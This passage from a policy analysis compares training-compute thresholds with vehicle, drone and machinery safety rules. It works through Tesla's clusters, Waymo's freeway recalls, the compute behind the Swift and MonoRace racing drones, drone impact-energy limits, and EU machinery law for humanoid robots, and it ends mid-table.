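Tesla publishes the size of its computing clusters, which is easy to mistake for training compute. Converge Digest's *Tesla activates Cortex 2 data center at GigaTexas* reports that in early 2026 Tesla listed one cluster equivalent to more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and another, still starting up, equivalent to more than 130,000.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If all 230,000 chips ran at 40% of that speed, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 30 hours and 10²⁶ in less than two weeks. Tesla could therefore train a driving model above every threshold now in force, but that doesn't mean it has done so.

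The clusters also serve Tesla's Optimus humanoid and other AI work, and any developer uses some of its chips for experiments that never reach a product. A month-long run on 2,000 chips would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, while a three-month run on all the clusters' chips would take about 7 × 10²⁶. Tesla's statements are consistent with either figure. Elon Musk said in 2024 that a lack of training compute wasn't holding the company back, according to DCD's *Tesla claims 50k GPU cluster will be live by end of month*. This is another reason not to assume that Tesla puts every chip into one model.

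### Large but not general-purpose

If Tesla did train a driving model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the European Commission's guidelines would normally exclude it because it outputs only movements. California's definition of a frontier model would probably exclude it too, because it isn't general-purpose. The model might merge, park and obey a police officer's hand signals, but these are all parts of driving, and it couldn't do an unrelated task such as summarising a page of text.

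A driving company could come under the EU's model rules because of a model other than the one that steers its cars. If it fine-tuned a large language model to interpret unusual scenes, that model might still count as general-purpose, as Google's robot planner probably does. Some companies also train models that generate street video for simulations. A large one that worked from text would at least meet the rules' criterion for type of output, so the rules might cover it but not the model that steers.

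### Who is supposed to be driving

Road-safety rules base legal duties on facts other than training compute, such as how much of the driving the system does. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a standard five-level scale for this, set out in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
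| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some conditions | Stays fully engaged throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Rides as a passenger in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

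A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as certain cities, kinds of road and types of weather. Waymo's robotaxis work at Level 4. Tesla's supervised system fits Level 2, since Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that a driver must actively supervise it and that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

The levels classify systems by what the driver is supposed to do, not by ability. If Tesla stopped requiring supervision in certain cities, the same model could move from Level 2 to Level 4 with no change in its training compute. The danger would change, though, because nobody would be there to catch its mistakes. A weakness of the scale is that a driver looking at a phone is still officially supervising.

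### Reporting crashes

NHTSA's order requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads. A crash is covered if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid a report by having the system switch off just before impact.

The company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car. For vehicles at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and the company must file monthly reports on many less serious crashes, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Fines for late or false reports can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

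NHTSA's reporting requirement is far broader than SB 53's. A small company on the agency's list would have to report within days if its car broke someone's leg, however little compute its model had used. Under SB 53, a start-up's robot could kill a warehouse worker without the company having to report it.

But the order doesn't cover near misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged after a public consultation, explaining that adding near misses would increase the burden on industry. The agency also learns about problems from the press and from drivers' complaints. Separately, manufacturers must notify it of safety defects and carry out recalls even if nobody has crashed.

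### Permission before driving

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but Britain and the EU require official approval first.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, and names an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

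Naming a responsible company in advance avoids much of the confusion that arises when a robot maker fine-tunes someone else's model, because responsibility doesn't depend on who trained which part or whether the last round of training used more than a third of the original compute. The Act isn't fully in force yet, and in 2025 the government said it was aiming for the second half of 2027.

Under EU vehicle type-approval, a national authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's processes, and its approval lets the manufacturer sell that type of vehicle across the EU. For fully driverless systems, rules from 2022 require the manufacturer to define the operating conditions, show how it manages safety, pass track and road tests, and report problems once the cars are in use. Those rules initially allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

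The 2024 text of the EU AI Act doesn't apply most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems directly to cars. High-risk systems are those the Act regulates because of their use or their role in a product's safety. ERTICO, a European transport partnership, lists vehicle safety components among the products that come under the high-risk rules in August 2028. But for cars, the Act tells the Commission to take most of the requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, so manufacturers will probably meet them through type-approval.

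### Thirteen cars in construction zones

A 2026 Waymo recall shows how the American system works when nobody has been hurt. Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned freeway construction zone. Five more entered such zones on 19 April. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events, and it restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

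The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo had only outlined the fix when NHTSA received the first version of the report, dated 17 June. The finished update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed any car that detected it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

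Waymo's report describes no collisions, so the crash-reporting order probably didn't apply. NHTSA learned the details because Waymo noticed the problem, judged it to be a safety defect and reported it.

Even after the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo again reported no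 collisions or injuries from these events.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Others also recorded violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 documented violations in Austin. Waymo updated its software, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

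### Are the cars safer than people?

A self-driving car can repeatedly enter closed lanes and still crash less often than a human driver. Waymo claims in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that crashes with serious injuries fell more than ten-fold. According to Rivers, by September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained in *Traffic Injury Prevention* the method behind an earlier comparison. They compared Waymo's crashes per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same places, based on police reports and mileage data. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

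That is strong evidence that the cars do well on city streets, but the company assessed its own cars, and the human figures excluded freeways. Serious crashes are also rare. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 per million miles, or 40 over 200 million miles. A 95% reduction would leave two, and two more would lower the reduction to 90%. A pile-up in a construction zone could injure several workers but add only one crash to the count.

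NHTSA designed its crash reports to give early warning of defects, so they are hard to use for comparing crash rates. Tesla's supervised system is even harder to assess, because its crash record depends on the driver's attention as well as the software.

### What a compute threshold would have added

Waymo decided on the June recall 58 days after the first car entered a construction zone, and by then twelve other cars had entered one too. If a compute threshold had covered Waymo's driving system, a regulator could have asked for a safety assessment long before April.

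Such an assessment probably would not have found the fault. Waymo didn't need a warning that construction zones mattered, because the driving data in its 2025 study already included them. A regulator would have needed to test how the cars responded to cones and closure signs at freeway speed, and no one could tell from a training-compute figure that this test was needed. Complying with existing frontier laws wouldn't have helped either, since their duties aren't aimed at faults like this one.

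The training-compute figure also couldn't have shown whether the cars were safe to return to the freeway. The June update might have used very little extra training, so the total could have been almost the same before and after it. Compute couldn't have identified which cars to recall either. Waymo chose them by whether they could drive themselves on freeways, a distinction based on operating conditions.

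A compute threshold might be more useful when a company replaces its driving model with a much larger one. Notice of a big training run would give a regulator months to prepare tests before thousands of cars received the new software. But a small update can introduce a serious fault, so the regulator would also need notice of updates that involve little training.

US authorities are considering tests of how the cars drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. A related plan, published by the White House budget office (OMB), would have NHTSA identify driving skills that it can assess with objective, repeatable tests. The plan starts with a request for public comment, so any requirement is probably years away. But a test with a closed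 ramp and a row of cones would have had a fair chance of revealing Waymo's fault before April, regardless of the model's size.

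## Small autonomous drones

Swift, a racing drone that beat human champions in 2022, is the clearest well-documented example of how much physical skill a developer can get from very little compute. Its control network took at least a few thousand times fewer operations to train than the largest driving model in Waymo's 2025 study, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁰.

### How Swift learned to race

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera. The drones can exceed 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the University of Zurich and Intel built a drone that could race without a pilot.

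Swift's perception system uses the drone's camera and motion sensors to estimate where it is, and a neural network that spots the corners of the gates helps correct the estimate. The control network receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It outputs four numbers: the total thrust and how fast to rotate around each of three axes.

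The researchers trained the control network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score rose when a drone got closer to the next gate or kept it in view, and fell for jerky commands and crashes. Training used 100 simulated drones flying at once and ran for 100 million simulated steps.

A network trained only in simulation tends to fly a real drone badly, because the simulator models some of the physics and the sensor errors inaccurately. The team therefore flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total and measured how its behaviour differed from the simulation. They added those differences to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

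Swift then raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the same track. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and its best time was half a second faster than any human's. It lost four races by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It did not account for its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that a change in lighting could make it fail, and note that it never learned to recover from a crash.

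### An upper bound on the compute

The main training run took 50 minutes on one workstation with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card made for video games. The card can perform at most about 36 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so over 3,000 seconds the limit is

(3.6 × 10¹³) × 3,000 ≈ 10¹⁷ FLOP

California's threshold of 10²⁶ is about a billion times higher. The EU's lowest threshold, 10²³, is about a million times higher.

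The true figure is probably far below this bound. The control network and a second network that judged its actions during training together had about 44,000 parameters. If the training used each simulated step ten times, the usual formula gives 6 × 44,000 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Much of the 50 minutes was probably spent simulating the flights.

The bound leaves out the extra training after the real flights. That training had a fifth as many simulated steps as the main run, although Heim and Koessler estimate that Swift's later training used about twice the compute of the first stage. The bound also leaves out the network that detects gates, whose training time Kaufmann and colleagues don't give. That network takes 40 milliseconds to process an image on the drone's small onboard computer, which can do about 1.3 trillion operations per second, so each image needs at most about 5 × 10¹⁰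 operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as processing it, so a million training images would add at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even with that and Heim and Koessler's higher figure for the later training, the total would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 200 million times less than California's threshold.

### The Abu Dhabi race

Swift raced on a track its developers had measured with a motion-capture system. Teams at an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi didn't have that advantage, because they couldn't measure the track precisely. The organisers also built the drones, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor on each, and banned outside tracking.

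A team from Delft University of Technology won with a system called MonoRace. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 100 km/h. The system's control network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, or roughly 10,000 parameters. The network runs on the drone's flight controller, a simple chip that normally just keeps a drone stable, and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

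MonoRace's margin over the human pilots is hard to judge because none of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either. It finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in any knockout heat was 19.71 seconds. Human pilots beat other AI teams in three heats. The result shows that the best autonomous drone could beat champions on an unfamiliar track, but not that autonomous drones in general had become better than human pilots.

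The Delft team trained several control networks during the event. The fastest completed the course in about 16 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights. Both networks were the same size, but the team had given them different rewards and safety margins, which changed how aggressively they flew. That difference would matter a great deal to someone standing near the track, but it might barely affect the training compute.

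### Why a lower threshold wouldn't help

To cover Swift, a regulator would have to set the threshold at around 10¹⁷ operations or lower. That would also cover a phone keyboard's next-word model with 10 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, which would take 6 × 10⁷ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the current wave of AI, would be over the threshold too, at about 5 × 10¹⁷.

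There would also be too many developers to oversee, because anyone with a gaming computer can do 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that thousands of teams entered a recent American contest for autonomous drones with a single camera and no GPS. Regulators would have no practical way to check developers' figures, because cloud providers can't report training runs done on home computers.

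A threshold that applied only to drone software would not cover the keyboard. But then the word "drone" would determine nearly all of what the rule covered, and the regulator might as well drop the number. Defining drone software by how developers train it would also be difficult, because the same methods suit harmless machines. The Delft researchers think their methods could help a robot vacuum cleaner move more smoothly and use less energy, according to 张 (2026) in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*.

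Compute thresholds might still affect drones indirectly. Someone who couldn't write a flight simulator might ask a frontier model to write one, and its developer could train the model to refuse requests plainly about hurting people. That wouldn't stop people who already know how to write one, and the methods behind Swift are public.

### What civil drone law measures

Aviation regulators assess small drones by how hard they could hit someone and where they will fly, rather than by training compute. Under the "open" category of the EU's 2019 drone regulations, people can fly drones under 25 kilograms without prior permission if they keep the drone in sight, stay below 120 metres and follow the limits for its class.

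| EU class | Main limits on the drone | Distance from people not involved in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g; top speed 19 m/s | May fly over them, but not over crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules transferred to a person's head at the drone's terminal velocity; top speed 19 m/s | Should not be expected to fly over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg; low-speed mode on most models | Usually 30 m, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
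| C3 | Under 25 kg; under 3 m across | None nearby, and 150 m from homes, businesses and parks |
| C4 | Under 25 kg; no automatic flight beyond basic stabilisation | Same as C3 |

A joule is roughly the energy of a 100-gram apple falling one metre. Limits on force and pressure serve a similar purpose for robots that work next to people.

Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The assessment covers factors such as how many people are on the ground and what other aircraft are nearby. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, need certification more like that of ordinary aircraft.

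In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's main rules for small drones, known as Part 107, cover most non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). They set four categories for flying over people:

| US category | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less, with no exposed blades that would cut skin |
| 2 | Injury less severe than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules), and no exposed blades that would cut skin |
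| 3 | The same with 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), but no flights over open-air gatherings and tight limits on flying over anyone else |
| 4 | An airworthiness certificate |

These limits are much more informative about an accident than training compute is. A moving drone's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 900-gram racing drone at 100 km/h carries about 350 joules. A rigid object that transferred a tenth of that to a bystander would exceed the Category 3 figure. The calculation would be the same whether a human pilot, a 10,000-parameter network or a frontier model controlled the drone. A manufacturer can also measure the impact in a laboratory before selling the drone.

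Mass alone is a cruder measure. A 250-gram drone meets the weight limit for Category 1 at any speed up to Part 107's general limit of 100 miles per hour. At 100 km/h it carries about 96 joules, more than six times the Category 2 figure. A light plastic drone would bend or break on impact and transfer only part of that energy, but its speed still matters. The EU deals with this by limiting the speed of its lightest class.

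None of these limits would have applied to the racers in Zurich and Abu Dhabi, because drone rules like these generally don't cover indoor flights. Outdoors in the EU, a home-built racer weighing 900 grams would have to stay as far from people as a C3 drone. If nobody could take over from its software, it would fall outside the open category and need an authorisation. That requirement depends on whether a person can intervene, so it would apply to Swift despite its tiny training run.

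### Choosing a target and flying in swarms

Weight and impact limits work best against accidental collisions and are much weaker against deliberate ones. A falling 240-gram drone is unlikely to kill anyone, but one that targets a cyclist's face could cause a serious crash. Software that recognises and follows a chosen person might add no weight, so the drone could stay in the lightest class.

Under EU rules, a "follow-me" mode in the lighter classes must keep the drone within 50 metres of its pilot and let the pilot take back control. Open-category drones may not drop things or carry dangerous goods. But the follow-me rule limits the drone's range without restricting whom it follows, and an attacker could install other software. A training-compute threshold would be no better, since a recognition network can be small enough to fall below it.

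The weight and energy limits also don't account for swarms, because they apply to each drone separately. Fifty 240-gram drones weigh 12 kilograms together, but each is under the 250-gram limit. Part 107 partly makes up for this by requiring a waiver for one person to pilot more than one drone at a time. Companies that put on drone light shows need this waiver, which lets the regulator ask how the drones avoid each other and what happens if the control system fails. The requirement works well for honest operators.

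The races suggest that flying in a group is a separate skill from flying fast. MonoRace came third when four autonomous drones raced together, because it couldn't avoid collisions. *On Your Own* (2025), which describes another autonomous racing system, lists coordinating several racers and ensuring safety among the unsolved problems. A regulator would need to test a swarm's drones together, since neither the weight of one drone nor the compute used to train it would show whether the group can fly safely.

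### Military drones

These laws largely don't cover drones built to kill. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it can still apply if a company also sells the same system for civilian use. The EU's civil drone rules don't cover military flights either.

International talks have focused on what a weapon does without a person. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That description covers the choice of target, which civil drone law handles badly, and it would apply to a weapon whatever the size of its model.

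Countries have found it easier to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons than on binding rules for them. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

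The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one country can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented formal treaty negotiations from starting. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and countries will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

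Activists say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

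## Factory robots and humanoids under rules triggered by the machine

EU machinery law covers a factory robot because it is a machine with moving parts that can hurt people. Its manufacturer has the same basic duties whether the robot follows a fixed program, a model trained with 10²² operations or a plan from a frontier model. The rules also cover a humanoid in a warehouse, but they fit it less well because they require the manufacturer to define in advance what the machine will do and where.

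### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 was going to regulate AI in machines directly, alongside machinery law. The Act classifies AI in a product as high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. A camera system that stops a saw when it detects a hand is a typical safety component. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, arrange human oversight, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure.

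Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two groups. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars, the Commission must write the requirements into the product laws instead. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's new law on machine safety, through a delegated act that applies by 2 August 2028.

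The main reason was to avoid assessing the same machine twice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. The manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine, including the AI, under machinery law.

That reason is weaker than it sounds, because manufacturers of Section A products already followed the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements as part of it. One assessment could have covered both laws. Manufacturers would still have had to work with two sets of requirements and technical standards, and the AI Act's standards are late. But lawmakers could have chosen the milder approach that the omnibus takes for products still in Section A, where the Commission can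 limit individual AI Act requirements if product law protects people at least as well.

Workplace safety bodies have been cautious about the move. KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment arrived at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP accepts that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but warns that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

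The Commission may also miss the August 2028 deadline, and the AI Act's requirements wouldn't fill the gap, because machinery has already left Section A. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to object to the delegated act and can extend that by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to finish the text by about the start of April 2028. Its slow review of the compute threshold suggests it could be late. A delay wouldn't leave machines unregulated, because the Machinery Regulation has some rules of its own for autonomous machines, which apply from 20 January 2027.

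The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reporting could matter a great deal for humanoids, because the manufacturer would presumably have to tell the authorities if a robot's high-risk AI seriously injured a worker, even if the model was trained with only 10²² operations.

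The Commission's list omits a useful duty. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide. This duty would have strengthened the position of a robot maker building on a model from Google or OpenAI, but the Commission doesn't have to carry it over into machinery law. Providers of general-purpose models must still give some documentation to companies that build on them, though this is less useful than access for testing.

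The omnibus also splits supervision between authorities. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and an AI system based on it, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises both. Systems related to machines and other Annex I products are an exception. If Google sold a humanoid based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the robot.

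### Which learning systems need an outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive. Most manufacturers, including most makers of industrial robots, will continue to assess their own machines. They identify the hazards, reduce them, document the evidence and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules.

For six kinds of product, the manufacturer must always use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Four of the six are mechanical, such as the lifts that raise cars in a garage. The other two involve machine learning:

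- safety components, sold separately, that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform a safety function
- machines with such a system built in, though the notified body assesses only that system and not the rest of the machine

A safety function protects people, and its failure could increase the risk to them. A neural network that recognises people and stops a robot before it reaches them clearly performs a safety function.

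Suppose a company sells a warehouse humanoid with two learned systems. A general control model, trained with 10²³ operations, turns camera images and instructions into movement. A much smaller network detects people, slows the robot when someone approaches and stops it if they come too close. The notified body would examine the small network. The control model probably wouldn't need an outside assessment because its function is to move boxes, even though it controls the arms' movements.

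Engineers usually keep protection separate from control because it is easier to prove that a simple system will stop a machine than that a complicated one will never make a mistake. The detector can prevent only some accidents, though. It could stop the humanoid from walking into a worker, but not from stacking a crate so badly that it falls on someone an hour later.

The company could also avoid the outside assessment by using a laser scanner with fixed rules. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed area, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, but it doesn't require the detector to use machine learning. This incentive to use laser scanners may be good, since engineers have long experience with them and know how they fail.

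The meaning of "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. Most robot models stop learning when their developer finishes training, and every robot runs the same fixed copy until the next update. A manufacturer could argue that such a model doesn't evolve. A regulator could reply that nobody wrote the model's behaviour by hand, and that few products would need an outside assessment if the rule applied only to machines that keep learning in use. The regulation's rules on risk assessment give the manufacturer's reading some support, because they refer to behaviour that evolves over the machine's life.

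### Is the control model high-risk?

The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, and the new definition is broader than the Machinery Regulation's idea of a safety function. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, automation or better performance, but includes AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The humanoid's control model would probably qualify, because a wrong movement could break someone's arm.

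That meets only one of the two conditions for a high-risk system. If machinery law doesn't require an outside assessment of the humanoid, its control model isn't high-risk, and the AI requirements due in 2028 won't cover it.

It is less clear whether the control model is high-risk if the humanoid also has the learned person detector, because a notified body then has to assess part of the machine. On one reading, that assessment satisfies the other condition, and the control model becomes high-risk too. Replacing the detector with a laser scanner would then make the control model no longer high-risk, even though it would move the arms in the same way. On a stricter reading, only the detector is high-risk, and the control model, the most capable AI in the robot, never is. Manufacturers cannot know which of their models the new requirements cover until the Commission chooses between these readings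 or similar ones.

### The task and the movement space

The Machinery Regulation also bars control systems that have self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy from making the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule applies to control as well as protection, so it should cover the humanoid's general model, subject to the same argument about "self-evolving". The manufacturer normally checks compliance itself. It must also make sure that someone can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software performing a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure this happens and keep the data for a year.

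The movement space of a fixed robot arm is easy to define. If the arm reaches 1.3 metres, engineers can fence off that area or add separate controls that stop the arm at chosen limits. A humanoid's space could be a set of warehouse aisles, with a separate positioning system that stops it at the boundary. This boundary works for the robot's body but less well for objects the robot drops, such as a box from a balcony.

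The task is harder to define for a humanoid with a general control model, because people would buy it partly to do jobs that nobody had listed beforehand. The manufacturer could define the task narrowly, as moving plastic crates of up to 15 kilograms between shelves and a conveyor, and test the robot with a good range of crates, but it would then have to block a request to fetch a ladder. If it defined the task as "handling objects in a warehouse", nearly everything the robot did would be within the task, and the rule would prevent very little.

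A broad definition means more work for manufacturers, however, because they must assess the hazards of a machine's intended use and of misuse they can reasonably foresee, and every new kind of object adds to that assessment. A company that claims its robot can handle anything in a kitchen has to consider knives, hot oil and broken glass. This extra work may do more to keep the definition narrow than the rule about staying within the task.

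Even a strict definition wouldn't prevent mistakes during the assigned job. A humanoid that crushes a worker's hand while passing the worker a crate is still doing its task within its movement space.

When a customer retrains the robot, the EU's rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on whether the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute. Under the Machinery Regulation, the customer becomes the manufacturer after making a substantial modification. This is roughly a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective devices or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. For example, a few hours of fine-tuning with 10¹⁹ operations might teach the humanoid to carry long metal bars. If it then needed a new protective system to avoid hitting people, the customer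 could take on all the manufacturer's duties. A fine-tuning run 100,000 times larger might have no such effect if the robot's movements stayed just as safe.

### How hard a robot may push

Robots that work near people without a fence usually either slow down and stop as someone approaches or keep the force of any contact too low to injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification from 2016, gives force and pressure limits for 29 parts of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes these limits.

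The limits are set roughly where contact starts to hurt. A robot may press on someone's chest or hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. In a brief collision, where the person can move away, the limit is twice as high. Designers aren't supposed to treat any contact with the face or skull as acceptable. The separate pressure limits matter because a thin edge can cut someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

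The specification also shows how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

Here v is the highest permitted speed in metres per second, F the force limit in newtons and k the stiffness of that part of the body. The body part and the robot's moving part have masses m₁ and m₂ in kilograms, which μ combines into one effective mass.

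For a brief blow to the chest, the force limit F is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and m₁ is 40 kilograms. If a robot arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, μ is about 3.6 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.93 metres per second. If a 60-kilogram humanoid walks into someone with its whole weight behind the contact, μ rises to 24 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.36 metres per second, about a quarter of a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. At that pace, the force would be about 1,080 newtons, nearly four times the limit.

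This calculation is rough because a padded body or a leg that gives way would soften the blow. A manufacturer can check the result by making the robot hit a sensor mounted on a spring of the right stiffness. The formula doesn't include training compute, and a better-trained model would reduce the force only if it moved the robot more slowly or avoided the collision.

The force limits also have a gap, because they don't cover what the robot is holding. An arm can move slowly and gently enough to meet every limit and still pour hot oil on a cook.

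### Robots that can fall

Stopping a fixed arm is fairly simple. The emergency stop cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot stopped this way may collapse. If a 60-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than the kinetic energy of a 900-gram racing drone at 100 km/h. The robot may therefore need to keep balancing during an emergency long enough to crouch or sit down.

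Control and protection are harder to separate when a safe stop depends on balance, because the software that keeps the robot upright may then perform a safety function. Many developers train that software by trial and error in simulation, much as the University of Zurich team trained Swift. A small balance network could therefore need an outside assessment even if the far larger model that chooses the robot's tasks doesn't.

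Manufacturers usually show that a machine complies with EU law by following harmonised standards, which the Commission has recognised for that purpose. But Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a guide in a trade magazine, reports that none of five international standards relevant to humanoids and legged robots had been published when the guide was written. ISO 25785-1, the most relevant to factories, covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in the final stage of approval.

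The same humanoid may also come under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or serves customers. A buyer therefore has to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be around it before checking whether it complies.

Standards for AI in machinery are missing too, according to EUROGIP. The omnibus lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own, but delays to the AI Act standards were one reason for the omnibus. So from January 2027, a humanoid manufacturer will have to show directly that its robot meets the law's general safety requirements, and a notified body will have few agreed tests to use.

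The missing standards are a weakness of rules triggered by the machine. A regulator can apply a compute threshold on the day it takes effect, while a good test for a falling humanoid may take years to develop. Once the test exists, it will be much more useful than the threshold.

### Other reasons to regulate a robot

Three recent measures cover robots for reasons other than ordinary machine safety. None of them counts training compute.

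| Measure | What brings a robot under it | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US Covered List, July 2026 | Foreign manufacture, movement on the ground, weight, a sensor, a network connection and control software | Hacking, surveillance and reliance on foreign suppliers |
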